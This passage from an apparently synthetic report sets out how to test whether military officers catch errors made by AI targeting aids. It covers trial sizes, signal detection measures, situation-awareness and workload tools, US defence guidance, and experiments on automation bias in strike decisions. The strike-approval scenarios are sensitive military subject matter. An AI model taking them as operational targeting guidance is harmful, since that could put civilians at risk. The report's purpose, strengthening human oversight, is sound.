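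The formula assumes that the 59 results are independent, as they would be if 59 officers each met one error. Showing five errors to one officer provides less information than showing one error to each of five officers, because a careful officer tends to catch all five and a careless one tends to miss several. The correlation between an officer's results measures this effect. It is 0 if those results are no more alike than results from different officers, and 1 if they are all the same. With five errors per officer and a correlation of 0.2, the required number of errors grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8. Each group then needs about 106 errors and therefore 22 officers, or 44 officers in total.

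| Seeded errors per officer | Officers per group | Seeded errors per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 5 | 22 | 110 |
| 10 | 17 | 170 |
| 20 | 15 | 300 |

Giving each officer more errors at first reduces the number of officers needed, but going from ten errors to 20 reduces it by only two per group and doubles the length of the session. With a correlation of 0.2, each group would need at least 12 officers, however many errors each officer was given. The 0.2 is a guess, which a small pilot can improve. If the correlation were 0.4, a trial with five errors per officer would need 31 officers per group.

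Many headquarters do not have 44 qualified officers to spare. A trial with eight per group would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the improvement, so if it found nothing, the staff could not conclude that showing the date was useless. They could look for a larger effect instead, since distinguishing 40% from 10% takes 11 officers per group. Distinguishing 15% from 10% would take 246 per group, more than most armies could assemble to test a change to a screen.

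Testing each officer with both screens reduces the number of officers needed, because differences between careful and careless people largely cancel out. But an officer who learns to look for dates on the new screen may keep looking for them on the old one. Half the officers should start with each screen to balance the effects of practice, although this doesn't prevent that carryover. Separate groups are safer when a change teaches people what to look for.

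### Time limits and workload

Evaluators need to run the trial at the pace of a real operation to judge whether oversight works, and again with unlimited time to learn whether more time would help officers find more. They can take the time limit for the timed run from the headquarters' own plans. In the earlier example of 20 reviewers and 1,000 targets, reviewers had an average of 9.6 minutes per target but only 4.2 during a busy hour, so the trial should include both limits.

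Officers should also have their usual other duties to handle during the trial. Evaluators can add radio calls that need an answer and a phone call from a colonel asking why the list is late. The AI office's framework recommends measuring workload in normal and abnormal conditions, and checking whether users understand the system's information during realistic spikes in work.

Each added condition can multiply the number of officers a trial needs. Two screens, two paces and two levels of fatigue make eight combinations, and 22 officers for each would come to 176. Evaluators can often use the same people to answer several questions. If they divide 44 officers into four groups of 11, covering both screens at both paces, all 44 contribute to both the comparison of screens and the comparison of paces. But such a trial is too small to show reliably whether the new screen helps only at the slower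 pace. If that is the main concern, the headquarters needs more officers or a narrower question.

### Writing the analysis plan first

Before collecting data, evaluators should write down the main question, the measure they will use to answer it and the result that would count as failure. The plan should state how many officers will take part and when the trial will stop. It also has to include rules for scoring ambiguous cases. For example, an officer might write "image looks old" in the log and approve the strike anyway. Some evaluators would count that as a catch because the officer noticed the error, and others as a miss because the strike went ahead. If evaluators choose the rule after seeing the results, they may pick whichever one suits the programme.

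Evaluators are also more likely to find a false effect if they test many measures. If a new screen has no effect on 20 independent measures, and evaluators test each at the 5% level, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will show a difference by luck. A supplier could truthfully report that difference and leave out the other results. Evaluators can prevent this by naming one main measure before the trial, and they can still explore the others for ideas to test in a later trial.

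The minefield simulation had the same problem on a larger scale, since 21 arrangements form 210 pairs. Even if all the arrangements were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about ten false differences. The INCOSE article therefore used a much stricter level. It also ignored differences too small to matter, which was sensible because with 5,000 runs almost any difference becomes statistically detectable. In a trial with 44 officers, the more likely mistake is to miss a difference that matters, so the plan should require evaluators to report the range of effects that the data cannot rule out.

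Evaluators assigned officers to groups, not individual files, so the analysis must also treat each officer as one unit. Otherwise, it will count 110 results from 22 people as 110 independent results and make the trial's findings seem more certain than they are.

### What official guidance requires

American guidance covers much of this, but mostly as a list of subjects to examine. The AI office's framework names 13 concepts. Seven concern what users understand: their mental model of the system, awareness of its limits, situation awareness, the explanations it gives, and whether its information is objective, useful and interpretable. Three affect the decision to use it: trust and reliance, workload, and emergence (unexpected behaviour that arises when people and systems interact). The last three are the division of work, usability and the quality of training.

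Four later documents, including Manual 5000.101 and the guidebook on AI-enabled systems, build on the framework or cover related topics. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act in the physical world. *Proposed Standard* (2025), from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), outlines a standard for Human-AI Systems Test and Evaluation (HAISTE).

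| Document | Standing | What it asks about people | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI office's framework, April 2024 | Advice | The 13 concepts, with suggested actions for each | Pass marks, and ready-made measures for explanations and emergence |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Binding, in effect from 9 December 2024 | Whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | Thresholds, sample sizes and how to seed errors |
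| DoD guidebook on AI-enabled systems, February 2025 | Advice | Restates the 13 concepts | Generative AI, which it leaves to later editions |
| DoD guidebook on autonomous systems, September 2025 | Advice | How people and autonomous machines work together | Decision aids that do not physically act |
| HFES standard, HAISTE | Still a proposal in June 2026 | Whether people detect and handle the AI's inaccuracies | Detailed methods and metrics, which are still to come |

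Only the manual creates obligations, and it applies to the department's own systems. The department revises these documents as the technology changes, so evaluators should confirm the current version of each before writing it into a contract.

The manual comes closest to requiring the trial in the example. It requires programmes to include a strategy for evaluating how people and machines work together, and testers must evaluate, among other things, the ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". A programme could apparently comply by testing six officers on one obvious error, because the manual does not specify how many errors users should face or what share they should catch.

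The larger gap concerns language models. The manual excludes generative AI until test procedures mature, the February guidebook postpones the subject, and the September guidebook excludes decision aids. None of the three properly covers the system used by an officer who approves a strike after reading a language model's summary. The HFES proposal would include AI of any type, but its working group of 12 has so far concentrated on an outline and an initial approach. The September guidebook also says that the department's measures of how people work with autonomous systems are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

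Evaluators can still choose to apply the manual's question about unexpected behaviour to a language model. They would have to supply the missing numbers themselves, starting with the share of errors that the headquarters' requirements allow its officers to miss.

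## Measuring whether operators catch the system's errors

After a trial, evaluators have a log of what the system recommended and what the operators did. They also know the correct answers because they prepared the files. In a hypothetical trial, software labels 200 buildings as military or civilian, and an officer accepts or rejects each label. The software labels 180 buildings correctly and 20 incorrectly. The officer accepts 176 of the correct labels and 14 of the incorrect ones.

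| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Label is right** | 176 correct acceptances | 4 false rejections |
| **Label is wrong** | 14 missed errors | 6 caught errors |

In a correct acceptance, the officer accepts a correct label, and in a caught error, the officer rejects a wrong one. Rejecting a correct label is a false rejection, which is a sign of under-reliance on the software. Accepting a wrong label is a missed error, which is a sign of over-reliance. Officers with calibrated reliance accept correct labels and reject wrong ones as far as the available information allows, so they would have few false rejections and few missed errors.

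### Why accuracy and override rates mislead

There are only two possible labels, so rejecting a wrong one produces the right one. The officer and the software together therefore label 182 of the 200 buildings correctly, or 91%, compared with 90% for the software alone. But the officer missed 14 of the software's 20 errors, or 70%. The accuracy figure doesn't show this because most of the software's labels are right, so an officer who accepted every label without looking would still score 90%.

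Suppose a more suspicious colleague catches 16 of the errors but rejects 14 correct labels. The colleague's accuracy is also 91%, but only four errors get through instead of 14. A headquarters that compared the two operators by accuracy would see no difference.

The override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, also doesn't show whether operators catch errors. The officer rejected ten labels, or 5%. That rate would be the same if all ten had been wrong, which would raise accuracy to 95%, or if all ten had been right, which would lower it to 85%. Researchers often report such figures anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 16 reported accuracy and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI.

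A high override rate can also become a goal in itself. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that the European Union's rules on human oversight may give suppliers a reason to design systems that encourage people to override them too often.

Evaluators therefore need to report the two rows of the table separately. The officer caught 30% of the errors and wrongly rejected 2.2% of the correct labels. Both figures are necessary because an officer who rejected every label would catch 100% of the errors. For the same reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing surprising but true statements among the errors. The 30% is a rough estimate because there were only 20 errors. The officer's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

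### Separating skill from willingness to object

An officer who misses 14 of 20 errors may be unable to tell wrong labels from correct ones, or may have doubts but rarely act on them. Evaluators can use signal detection theory to distinguish these explanations, treating a software error as the signal and the officer's rejection of a label as the response. The hit rate H is the share of errors the officer rejects, here 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30. The false-alarm rate FA is the share of correct labels the officer rejects, here 4 ÷ 180 = 0.022.

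The theory assumes that every label arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong labels arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap, like two bell curves drawn partly on top of each other. The officer rejects a label when suspicion passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations, the usual unit of spread:

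d′ = z(H) − z(FA) = −0.52 − (−2.01) ≈ 1.49

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)] = −½ × [−0.52 + (−2.01)] ≈ 1.27

A d′ of 0 would mean that the officer cannot tell wrong labels from correct ones, while 1.49 means that the officer can do so moderately well. A criterion of 0 would put the threshold for rejecting a label at the midpoint, and a positive criterion means that the officer needs stronger grounds for suspicion before rejecting one. This officer's criterion of 1.27 is high. With the same d′ and a criterion of 0, the officer would catch about 15 of the 20 errors instead of six, but would also reject about 41 correct labels instead of four.

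A low d′ and a high c require different repairs. If d′ is low, officers need something that makes errors easier to recognise, such as newer images, better training or more time. If d′ is reasonable and c is high, officers notice more errors than they act on, and the designer should look for what discourages them from refusing, perhaps a quota or a form that only refusals require. The suspicious colleague who caught 16 errors has a d′ of 2.26 and a c of 0.29, so he or she is better at recognising errors and also readier to object.

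These formulas don't work when an officer catches every error or none, because z is then infinite. This happens often in short trials. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues also use, adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so an officer who catches five errors out of five gets a hit rate of 5.5 ÷ 6, or 0.92.

A single d′ can also hide differences between kinds of error. Suppose the 20 errors were ten civilian buildings labelled military, of which the officer caught one, and ten military buildings labelled civilian, of which the officer caught five. The officer would have caught 30% of all the errors but only 10% of those most likely to kill civilians. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) gives another reason to analyse the two labels separately. A person working with a yes-or-no system does best with two thresholds, needing less evidence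 to call something a signal when the system has flagged it than when it has not.

Evaluators also have to say what they count as the signal. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) applied the theory to an experiment in which 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. The signal was the presence of the theme, not a mistake by the AI. Some participants worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ detectably between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people who worked alone, while people who only explored the evidence needed about as much as those who worked alone. Participants who knew more about the task were more sensitive,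 but their knowledge had no detectable effect on how much evidence they needed.

In the military equivalent, officers would become more willing to call buildings military, and neither accuracy nor d′ would reveal the change. Evaluators can check for it by reanalysing the same log with "the building is military" as the signal and comparing the result with that of officers who saw no labels.

### What each mistake costs

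A threshold of 1.27 is not wrong in itself. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking in a similar way and finds that a tendency to accept advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can reduce it when the person is more accurate. But accuracy counts every mistake equally, and a commander may not. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best threshold, which in this trial amounts to:

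β* = (right labels ÷ wrong labels) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)

Each cost includes the benefit that the right decision would have brought. The result is β* ("beta"), and rejecting a label is worthwhile once the evidence is β* times as likely to occur with a wrong label as with a right one. The best criterion is the natural logarithm of β*, divided by d′. The table applies this formula to the officer's d′ of 1.49.

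| A missed error is as bad as | Best criterion | Errors caught, of 20 | Right labels rejected, of 180 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false rejection | 1.48 | 5 | 2 | 91% |
| 1.4 false rejections | 1.27 | 6 | 4 | 91% |
| 9 false rejections | 0 | 15 | 41 | 77% |
| 20 false rejections | −0.54 | 18 | 75 | 61% |

The officer's actual threshold is the best one only if a missed error is about 1.4 times as bad as a false rejection. Few commanders would choose so low a ratio if the missed error were a school labelled as a barracks. If they consider a missed error 20 times as bad, the best threshold would have the officer reject 75 correct labels to catch 18 wrong ones, even though accuracy would fall to 61%.

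Rejecting 75 correct labels would be hard to sustain, and the headquarters can address this in two ways. It can improve the officer's ability to recognise errors. At a d′ of 2.5, the officer could catch about 19 of the 20 errors while rejecting about 32 correct labels. The headquarters can also send each rejected label to a second analyst for ten minutes instead of cancelling the strike. A false rejection would then do little harm, so the officer could make more of them.

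The best criterion also depends on how often the software is wrong. If a missed error is as bad as nine false rejections, the best criterion is 0 when 10% of labels are wrong, as in this trial, but about 1.6 when only 1% are. A trial with many seeded errors may therefore estimate an officer's d′ fairly well but poorly predict the criterion the officer will use in normal duty.

### Recording what operators thought first

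The log so far shows whether the officer accepted a wrong label, but not whether the label changed the officer's mind. Evaluators can find out by asking the officer for a decision before showing the software's label and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used some version of this method.

Suppose the officer, working alone, judges 152 of the 200 buildings correctly, or 76%. Among the 20 buildings that the software labels wrongly, the officer is right about 12 at first, but switches to the wrong answer on six of them after seeing the software's label. On the other eight, the officer makes the same mistake as the software before seeing the label. The officer therefore misses 14 of the software's errors. Seeing the label causes six of these misses, while preventing the other eight would require better evidence or training.

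In the same log, the software was right about 180 buildings. The officer was wrong about 40 of these at first and corrected 36 after seeing the software's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls such corrections "correct AI reliance" and calls keeping a right answer despite wrong advice "correct self-reliance". This officer made 90% of the possible corrections but kept only 50% of the right answers that the software contradicted.

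Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting errors from synergy, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone, and they describe synergy as more demanding. The officer and the software meet this standard of effective oversight, scoring 91% together, against 76% for the officer alone and 90% for the software alone. But the officer still misses most of the software's errors. A government that presents the officer as a safeguard should therefore report the share of errors caught as well as the combined score.

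People who commit to an answer before seeing the system's advice may examine that advice more critically than they otherwise would, so this method could overstate how many errors they normally catch. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which includes making people think before they see advice, among the methods that improved reliance. If officers at the headquarters normally see the label first, evaluators should ask for a first decision on only some of the files and check whether officers catch more errors on those than on the rest.

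### Questioning operators during a pause

An officer's decisions do not show what the officer knew. The best-established way to find out is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed for simulators. Evaluators first list what an operator needs to know at each stage of the scenario. They then stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions that have definite answers. Afterwards they compare the answers with the simulation's record and let the exercise continue.

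The questions cover all three parts of situation awareness. An officer reviewing a building might have to say when the latest image was taken, whether the traffic at the gate suggests soldiers or pupils, and who is likely to be inside at eight the next morning. An officer who gets the date wrong either missed it or forgot it. An officer who knows the date but still expects the building to be empty in the morning has misinterpreted the information, and showing the date in larger type would not fix that.

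An Iranian experiment in emergency medicine illustrates the effort involved. *Virtual reality simulation with eye-tracking feedback versus mannequin-based training for situational awareness* used 17 true-or-false questions: seven on perception, four on comprehension and six on what would happen next. The researchers paused the scenario three times. The assessment took 14 minutes, including about eight for the scenario, so questioning took up more than 40% of the session. Someone who guessed every answer would get eight or nine right on average, which is a reason to prefer questions with more than two possible answers.

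*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) had the most extensive evidence of validity, and the paper suggests it as current best practice, although users found it awkward. Asking officers to rate their own awareness is much easier, but an officer who has overlooked a school won't know to give a lower rating.

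Pauses are harder to arrange outside a simulator. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a compromise from a military training exercise, in which a questionnaire appeared on staff officers' screens at two set times each day. To write the questions, the questionnaire's designers needed to know in advance what would happen in the exercise, which is difficult if participants can act freely. Another method, SPAM, avoids the pause by questioning people while they work, but this gives them an extra task. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, studied whether recordings of brain activity could remove the need for interruptions, with fewer than 30 participants for each type of recording.

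Questions can also reveal what is being tested. An officer who has just been asked to recall the date of an image will probably look for dates on the next file. Evaluators can hide the important question among others, or ask it only after the last seeded error.

### Measuring workload

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance from 0 to 100, where a high score for performance means that they think they did badly. In the full version, they also go through all 15 pairs of these six scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times they chose it.

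Suppose an officer gives 80 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 90 for time pressure, 70 for effort, 50 for frustration and 40 for performance. The simple average is 57. If the officer's weights are 4, 0, 5, 3, 1 and 2 in the same order, the weighted average is 74. Many researchers skip the weights to save time, so evaluators should check which version each trial used before comparing scores between trials.

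No universal limit marks overload, so a score of 74 does not by itself show that an officer was overloaded. Scores are more useful for comparing the same officers under different conditions, such as 10 and 20 files an hour. If workload rises but officers catch as many errors as before, they are compensating with effort and may not be able to keep it up all night. The questionnaire also relies on memory and gives one figure for the whole session, so it can miss a five-minute surge in work. Officers may also give low ratings if they think admitting strain will harm their careers.

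### Does stated trust predict behaviour?

Trust questionnaires are popular because they are quick. In a common one, people use a system and then rate 12 statements of trust or distrust from 1 to 7. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item version that predicts people's intention to rely on an AI, but adds that a trust score alone cannot establish good judgement. Two officers who trust their systems may give identical answers even if one system is excellent and the other is bad.

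Researchers usually measure trust because it is supposed to guide behaviour. *Trust in automation* (2004), a classic review, argued that trust guides reliance especially when a system is too complicated to understand completely. Later evidence suggests that the link is weak. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation between trust and use of automation was "quite low". When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it.

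In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators carry out four simulated flying tasks at once, in trials of about five minutes. The aviators could hand any task to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their general attitude to technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used the automation, and they used it about equally at both levels of reliability. But they were more likely to follow a prompt to switch it on when they felt busier.

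Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link between trust and behaviour, and five minutes is little time to learn how reliable a system is. But the result agrees with Patton and Wickens's larger body of evidence, and these participants were professionals who averaged nearly 2,200 flying hours.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger relationship, with a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI and how often they agreed with it. Even so, stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. When participants were grouped by the kind of explanation they saw, the correlation within each group was negative, although in one group it was small enough to be due to chance. The overall correlation can still be positive if what some groups were shown led them to both trust the system more and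 agree with it more. Evaluators who pool officers from two screen designs could therefore wrongly conclude that trust increases acceptance.

The timing of the question may matter too. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that in earlier studies people's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance, and proposes that the trust they report just before a decision might predict it. If so, evaluators would have to ask repeatedly during a session, which may itself make officers more wary.

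Trust ratings are still useful for checking whether officers notice a change in the system. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, average trust was 3.14 with the more reliable automation and 2.30 with the less reliable automation. Showing people more about the basis of the advice did not affect trust, but it lowered their workload and cut the average time for a correct decision from 18 seconds to 13.5, which a trial measuring only trust would have missed.

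### Eyes, clicks and reasons

Recording what people do avoids some of the problems of asking them questions. Eye tracking uses cameras to estimate where on the screen an officer is looking. It can show that the officer never looked at the date of an image, so the officer cannot have considered it. A long look proves less, because people can look at a date without realising that it matters. Moens and colleagues therefore class eye tracking as a measure of perception only. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* cites a finding that where people looked predicted their SAGAT scores, so the two methods can support each other. The equipment needs calibration for each person, and it cannot track the eyes of an officer who turns to talk to a colleague.

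Software logs are a cheaper way to record which sources the officer opened, in what order and for how long. The total time per file is weak evidence of accuracy by itself. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who saw a recommendation took an average of 28.9 seconds and people who explored the evidence without one took 48.5, with no detectable difference in accuracy.

Comparing the time spent on right and wrong labels is more informative. If an officer spends 40 seconds on right labels and 41 on wrong ones, the wrong ones probably did not look unusual. If the officer instead spends 75 seconds on wrong labels but still accepts most of them, something seemed odd and the officer deferred to the software. This comparison can support or cast doubt on an explanation of the missed errors based on d′ and c.

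Evaluators can also ask officers to justify a decision. Peh and colleagues recommend letting people finish a task with an AI, then switching it off and questioning them about their work, though they have tested this mainly on simulated candidates. In the building trial, evaluators could take away the screen after a random tenth of the decisions and ask for the two strongest pieces of evidence and one reason for doubt. They would score the answers against a list experts prepared beforehand. An officer who can only repeat the software's summary has accepted the conclusion without examining the evidence behind it.

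People can also make a decision for bad reasons and invent good ones afterward, and articulate officers will do this better than others. Officers who expect questions may check more carefully than usual, so evaluators should run some sessions without questions and see whether officers catch fewer errors in them.

### Matching measures to the requirements for control

The six requirements for human control need different evidence, and no single score covers them.

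| Requirement | Most useful measures | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Share of errors caught at different time limits, with review times and NASA-TLX | Workload ratings can miss short peaks |
| Information | SAGAT questions, supported by eye tracking and logs of opened sources | Officers may know a fact and not use it |
| Understanding | d′ for each kind of error, and whether checking increases where the system is weak | Results apply only to the kinds of error in the trial |
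| Alternatives | How often officers choose a better option that the system did not list | A yes-or-no trial cannot measure this |
| Authority to refuse | The criterion c, compared with the doubts officers report, and what happens after each refusal | A high c may reflect habit instead of pressure |
| Traceability | Officers' reasons compared with the log | A good record can describe a bad decision |

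Trust does not appear in the table because none of the six requirements is that officers should trust the system, or distrust it.

Every measure of error-catching depends on someone knowing the right answers. Evaluators can count the seeded errors an officer missed, but an error that neither they nor the officer recognised is logged as a correct acceptance. If the experts who prepared the files made the same mistake as the software about ten buildings, officers who accepted the wrong labels would get credit for doing so, and an officer who correctly rejected them would appear over-suspicious.

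The measures also cover only what the officer does, while Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Catching six errors prevents no harm if the strikes go ahead anyway, and missing 14 may cause little harm if another team checks the same buildings an hour later. A test of one officer and one screen cannot show whether either would happen.

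## What experiments on military tasks have found

Few experiments on automation bias have used military tasks, and fewer have recruited soldiers. Their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, people reversed more than half of their judgements about whom to kill when a robot contradicted them. In another, AI labels made no detectable difference to whether officer cadets fired. Some of the differences between results are smaller when they are expressed on the same scale.

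### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest behavioural experiment of this kind, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft with either ten or seven seconds for each. The images hid part of each aircraft, and in the five harder rounds they hid one of the three features completely.

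After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice and could change their minds. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers described it either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still being tested and trained, and its advice was either right or wrong. These three factors made eight conditions, and in a ninth participants received no advice. The researchers assigned the conditions at random, so the advice was right only about half the time, and the adviser's description gave no clue to whether the advice was right.

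How often participants changed their answers after AI advice varied with their scores on an index of knowledge of, familiarity with and experience with AI. Those with the lowest scores changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. But the result for the highest scorers rests on few people, as only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

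Changing a wrong answer to follow correct AI advice is not automation bias, so it is more useful to look at whether changes prompted by the advice corrected mistakes or introduced them. Among participants who did badly in practice, the share of these changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% for those who knew least about AI to nearly 70% for those who knew most. Those who knew more were therefore better at choosing when to follow the advice, although the experiment can't show that their knowledge was the cause.

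### The West Point comparison

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison uses only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check each aircraft against the guide.

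Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate (44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians). Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets relied on AI more appropriately. They also conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice, but this conclusion is less well supported.

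The 3.9% is 20 out of 516 trials, but those trials appear to include the ones in which the AI was right, when there was no wrong advice to follow. If the AI was wrong in half of them, as the random design implies, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 trials, or 7.8%. The same calculation for civilians gives 143 of 796, or 18%. A statistical model in the paper confirms this, with rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. It covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets still followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians, but civilians followed it nearly one time in five, rather than the one in eleven found by counting all trials.

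Even these rates include participants whose first answer was already wrong and who therefore agreed with the wrong advice. The advice could mislead only those who started with the right answer. During practice, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If both groups were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice contradicted a right answer in about 199 of the cadets' trials and 414 of the civilians'. Cadets would then have abandoned about 10% of those right answers, and civilians about 35%.

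The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. The count of 229 rejections probably includes every trial in which a cadet received correct advice and kept the same answer, even if that answer was already right. If the AI was right in about 258 trials, 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected 89% of its correct advice, which is implausible for people who were usually right on their own. At 77% accuracy, the cadets would have disagreed with correct advice in only about 59 trials, so they would have agreed with it in at least 170 of the 229 trials counted as rejections.

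The published figures therefore don't give a usable rate of algorithm aversion or show that it was more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Since the experiment recorded everyone's first answer, a reanalysis could at least exclude the people who already agreed with the AI.

### Does training explain the difference?

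Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, but accept that they cannot prove it. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Cadets scored higher on the index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, and were more sceptical of AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the reverse was true of the civilians. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested, while the young civilians barely distinguished between the two. Giving weight to such a description is sensible if it is reliable, but in this experiment it was not, and a supplier could easily make the same claim about its product.

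The two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy, West Point, which selects its students, while the civilians came from nine countries. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, in return for a tiny bonus in their course marks. The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task does not depend on technical knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI had changed little. But by 2025 many young people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes, which could have made civilians more cautious too.

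The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians scored 52% in practice, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. A gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. However, five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may have removed only part of its effect. The same model shows no detectable effect of AI background, which fits poorly with the theory that exposure to AI protected the cadets.

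A fairer test of training would randomly assign half of a year group to take an AI course before the experiment and the other half to take it afterwards. It would also use a task closer to the job. The cadets had seconds to judge a picture, and nothing happened if they were wrong. An officer reviewing a strike may have several minutes, other sources to consult and a commander waiting for an answer. The 8.3% therefore can't be used to estimate the share of wrong strike recommendations that trained officers would approve.

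### Robots and simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a task that made people rely on memory, whereas participants in the aircraft task could check a guide. In the first of two experiments, 135 participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each marking enemies or civilians. One image then returned without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

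A humanlike robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. The robot told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. These figures imply that they abandoned about 53% of their right answers and corrected about 72% of their wrong ones. They therefore used some judgement about when to give way, but their accuracy still fell because they had started with more right answers than wrong ones.

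Participants who reversed an answer had been less confident in it (49 out of 100) than those who kept theirs (66). People who considered the robot more intelligent were also more likely to follow it. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen, although in the second experiment people trusted the most humanlike virtual robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

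Nobody told participants whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to represent real targeting procedures. The task most resembles a case where an officer glimpsed something on a drone feed and cannot replay it. A headquarters that records its drone video could avoid putting officers in that position.

### When soldiers resist the AI

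In a 2024 experiment, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found no sign of such deference among 81 trainee officers in Australia (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). They showed each trainee 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. The trainee controlled a remote weapon and had to protect colleagues from a stranger, who might be carrying a weapon or only a phone or camera. Some clips had labels in the style of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. The rules allowed trainees to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

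Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. What the stranger carried mattered much more. In one set of clips, trainees did far worse when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle. If the published model is a standard logit, its estimates for the clearer footage imply that trainees were right about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only 29% of the time when the stranger held a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera.

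Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees relied on what they could see for themselves, and that warning them that the labels could be wrong may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. A label that names a visible object adds little information, so the result applies more to simple labels than to software that combines sources an officer can't see.

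*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports open distrust of AI. The researchers ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They built a close replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants approved strikes more readily if human officers, not the AI, had supplied the intelligence. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

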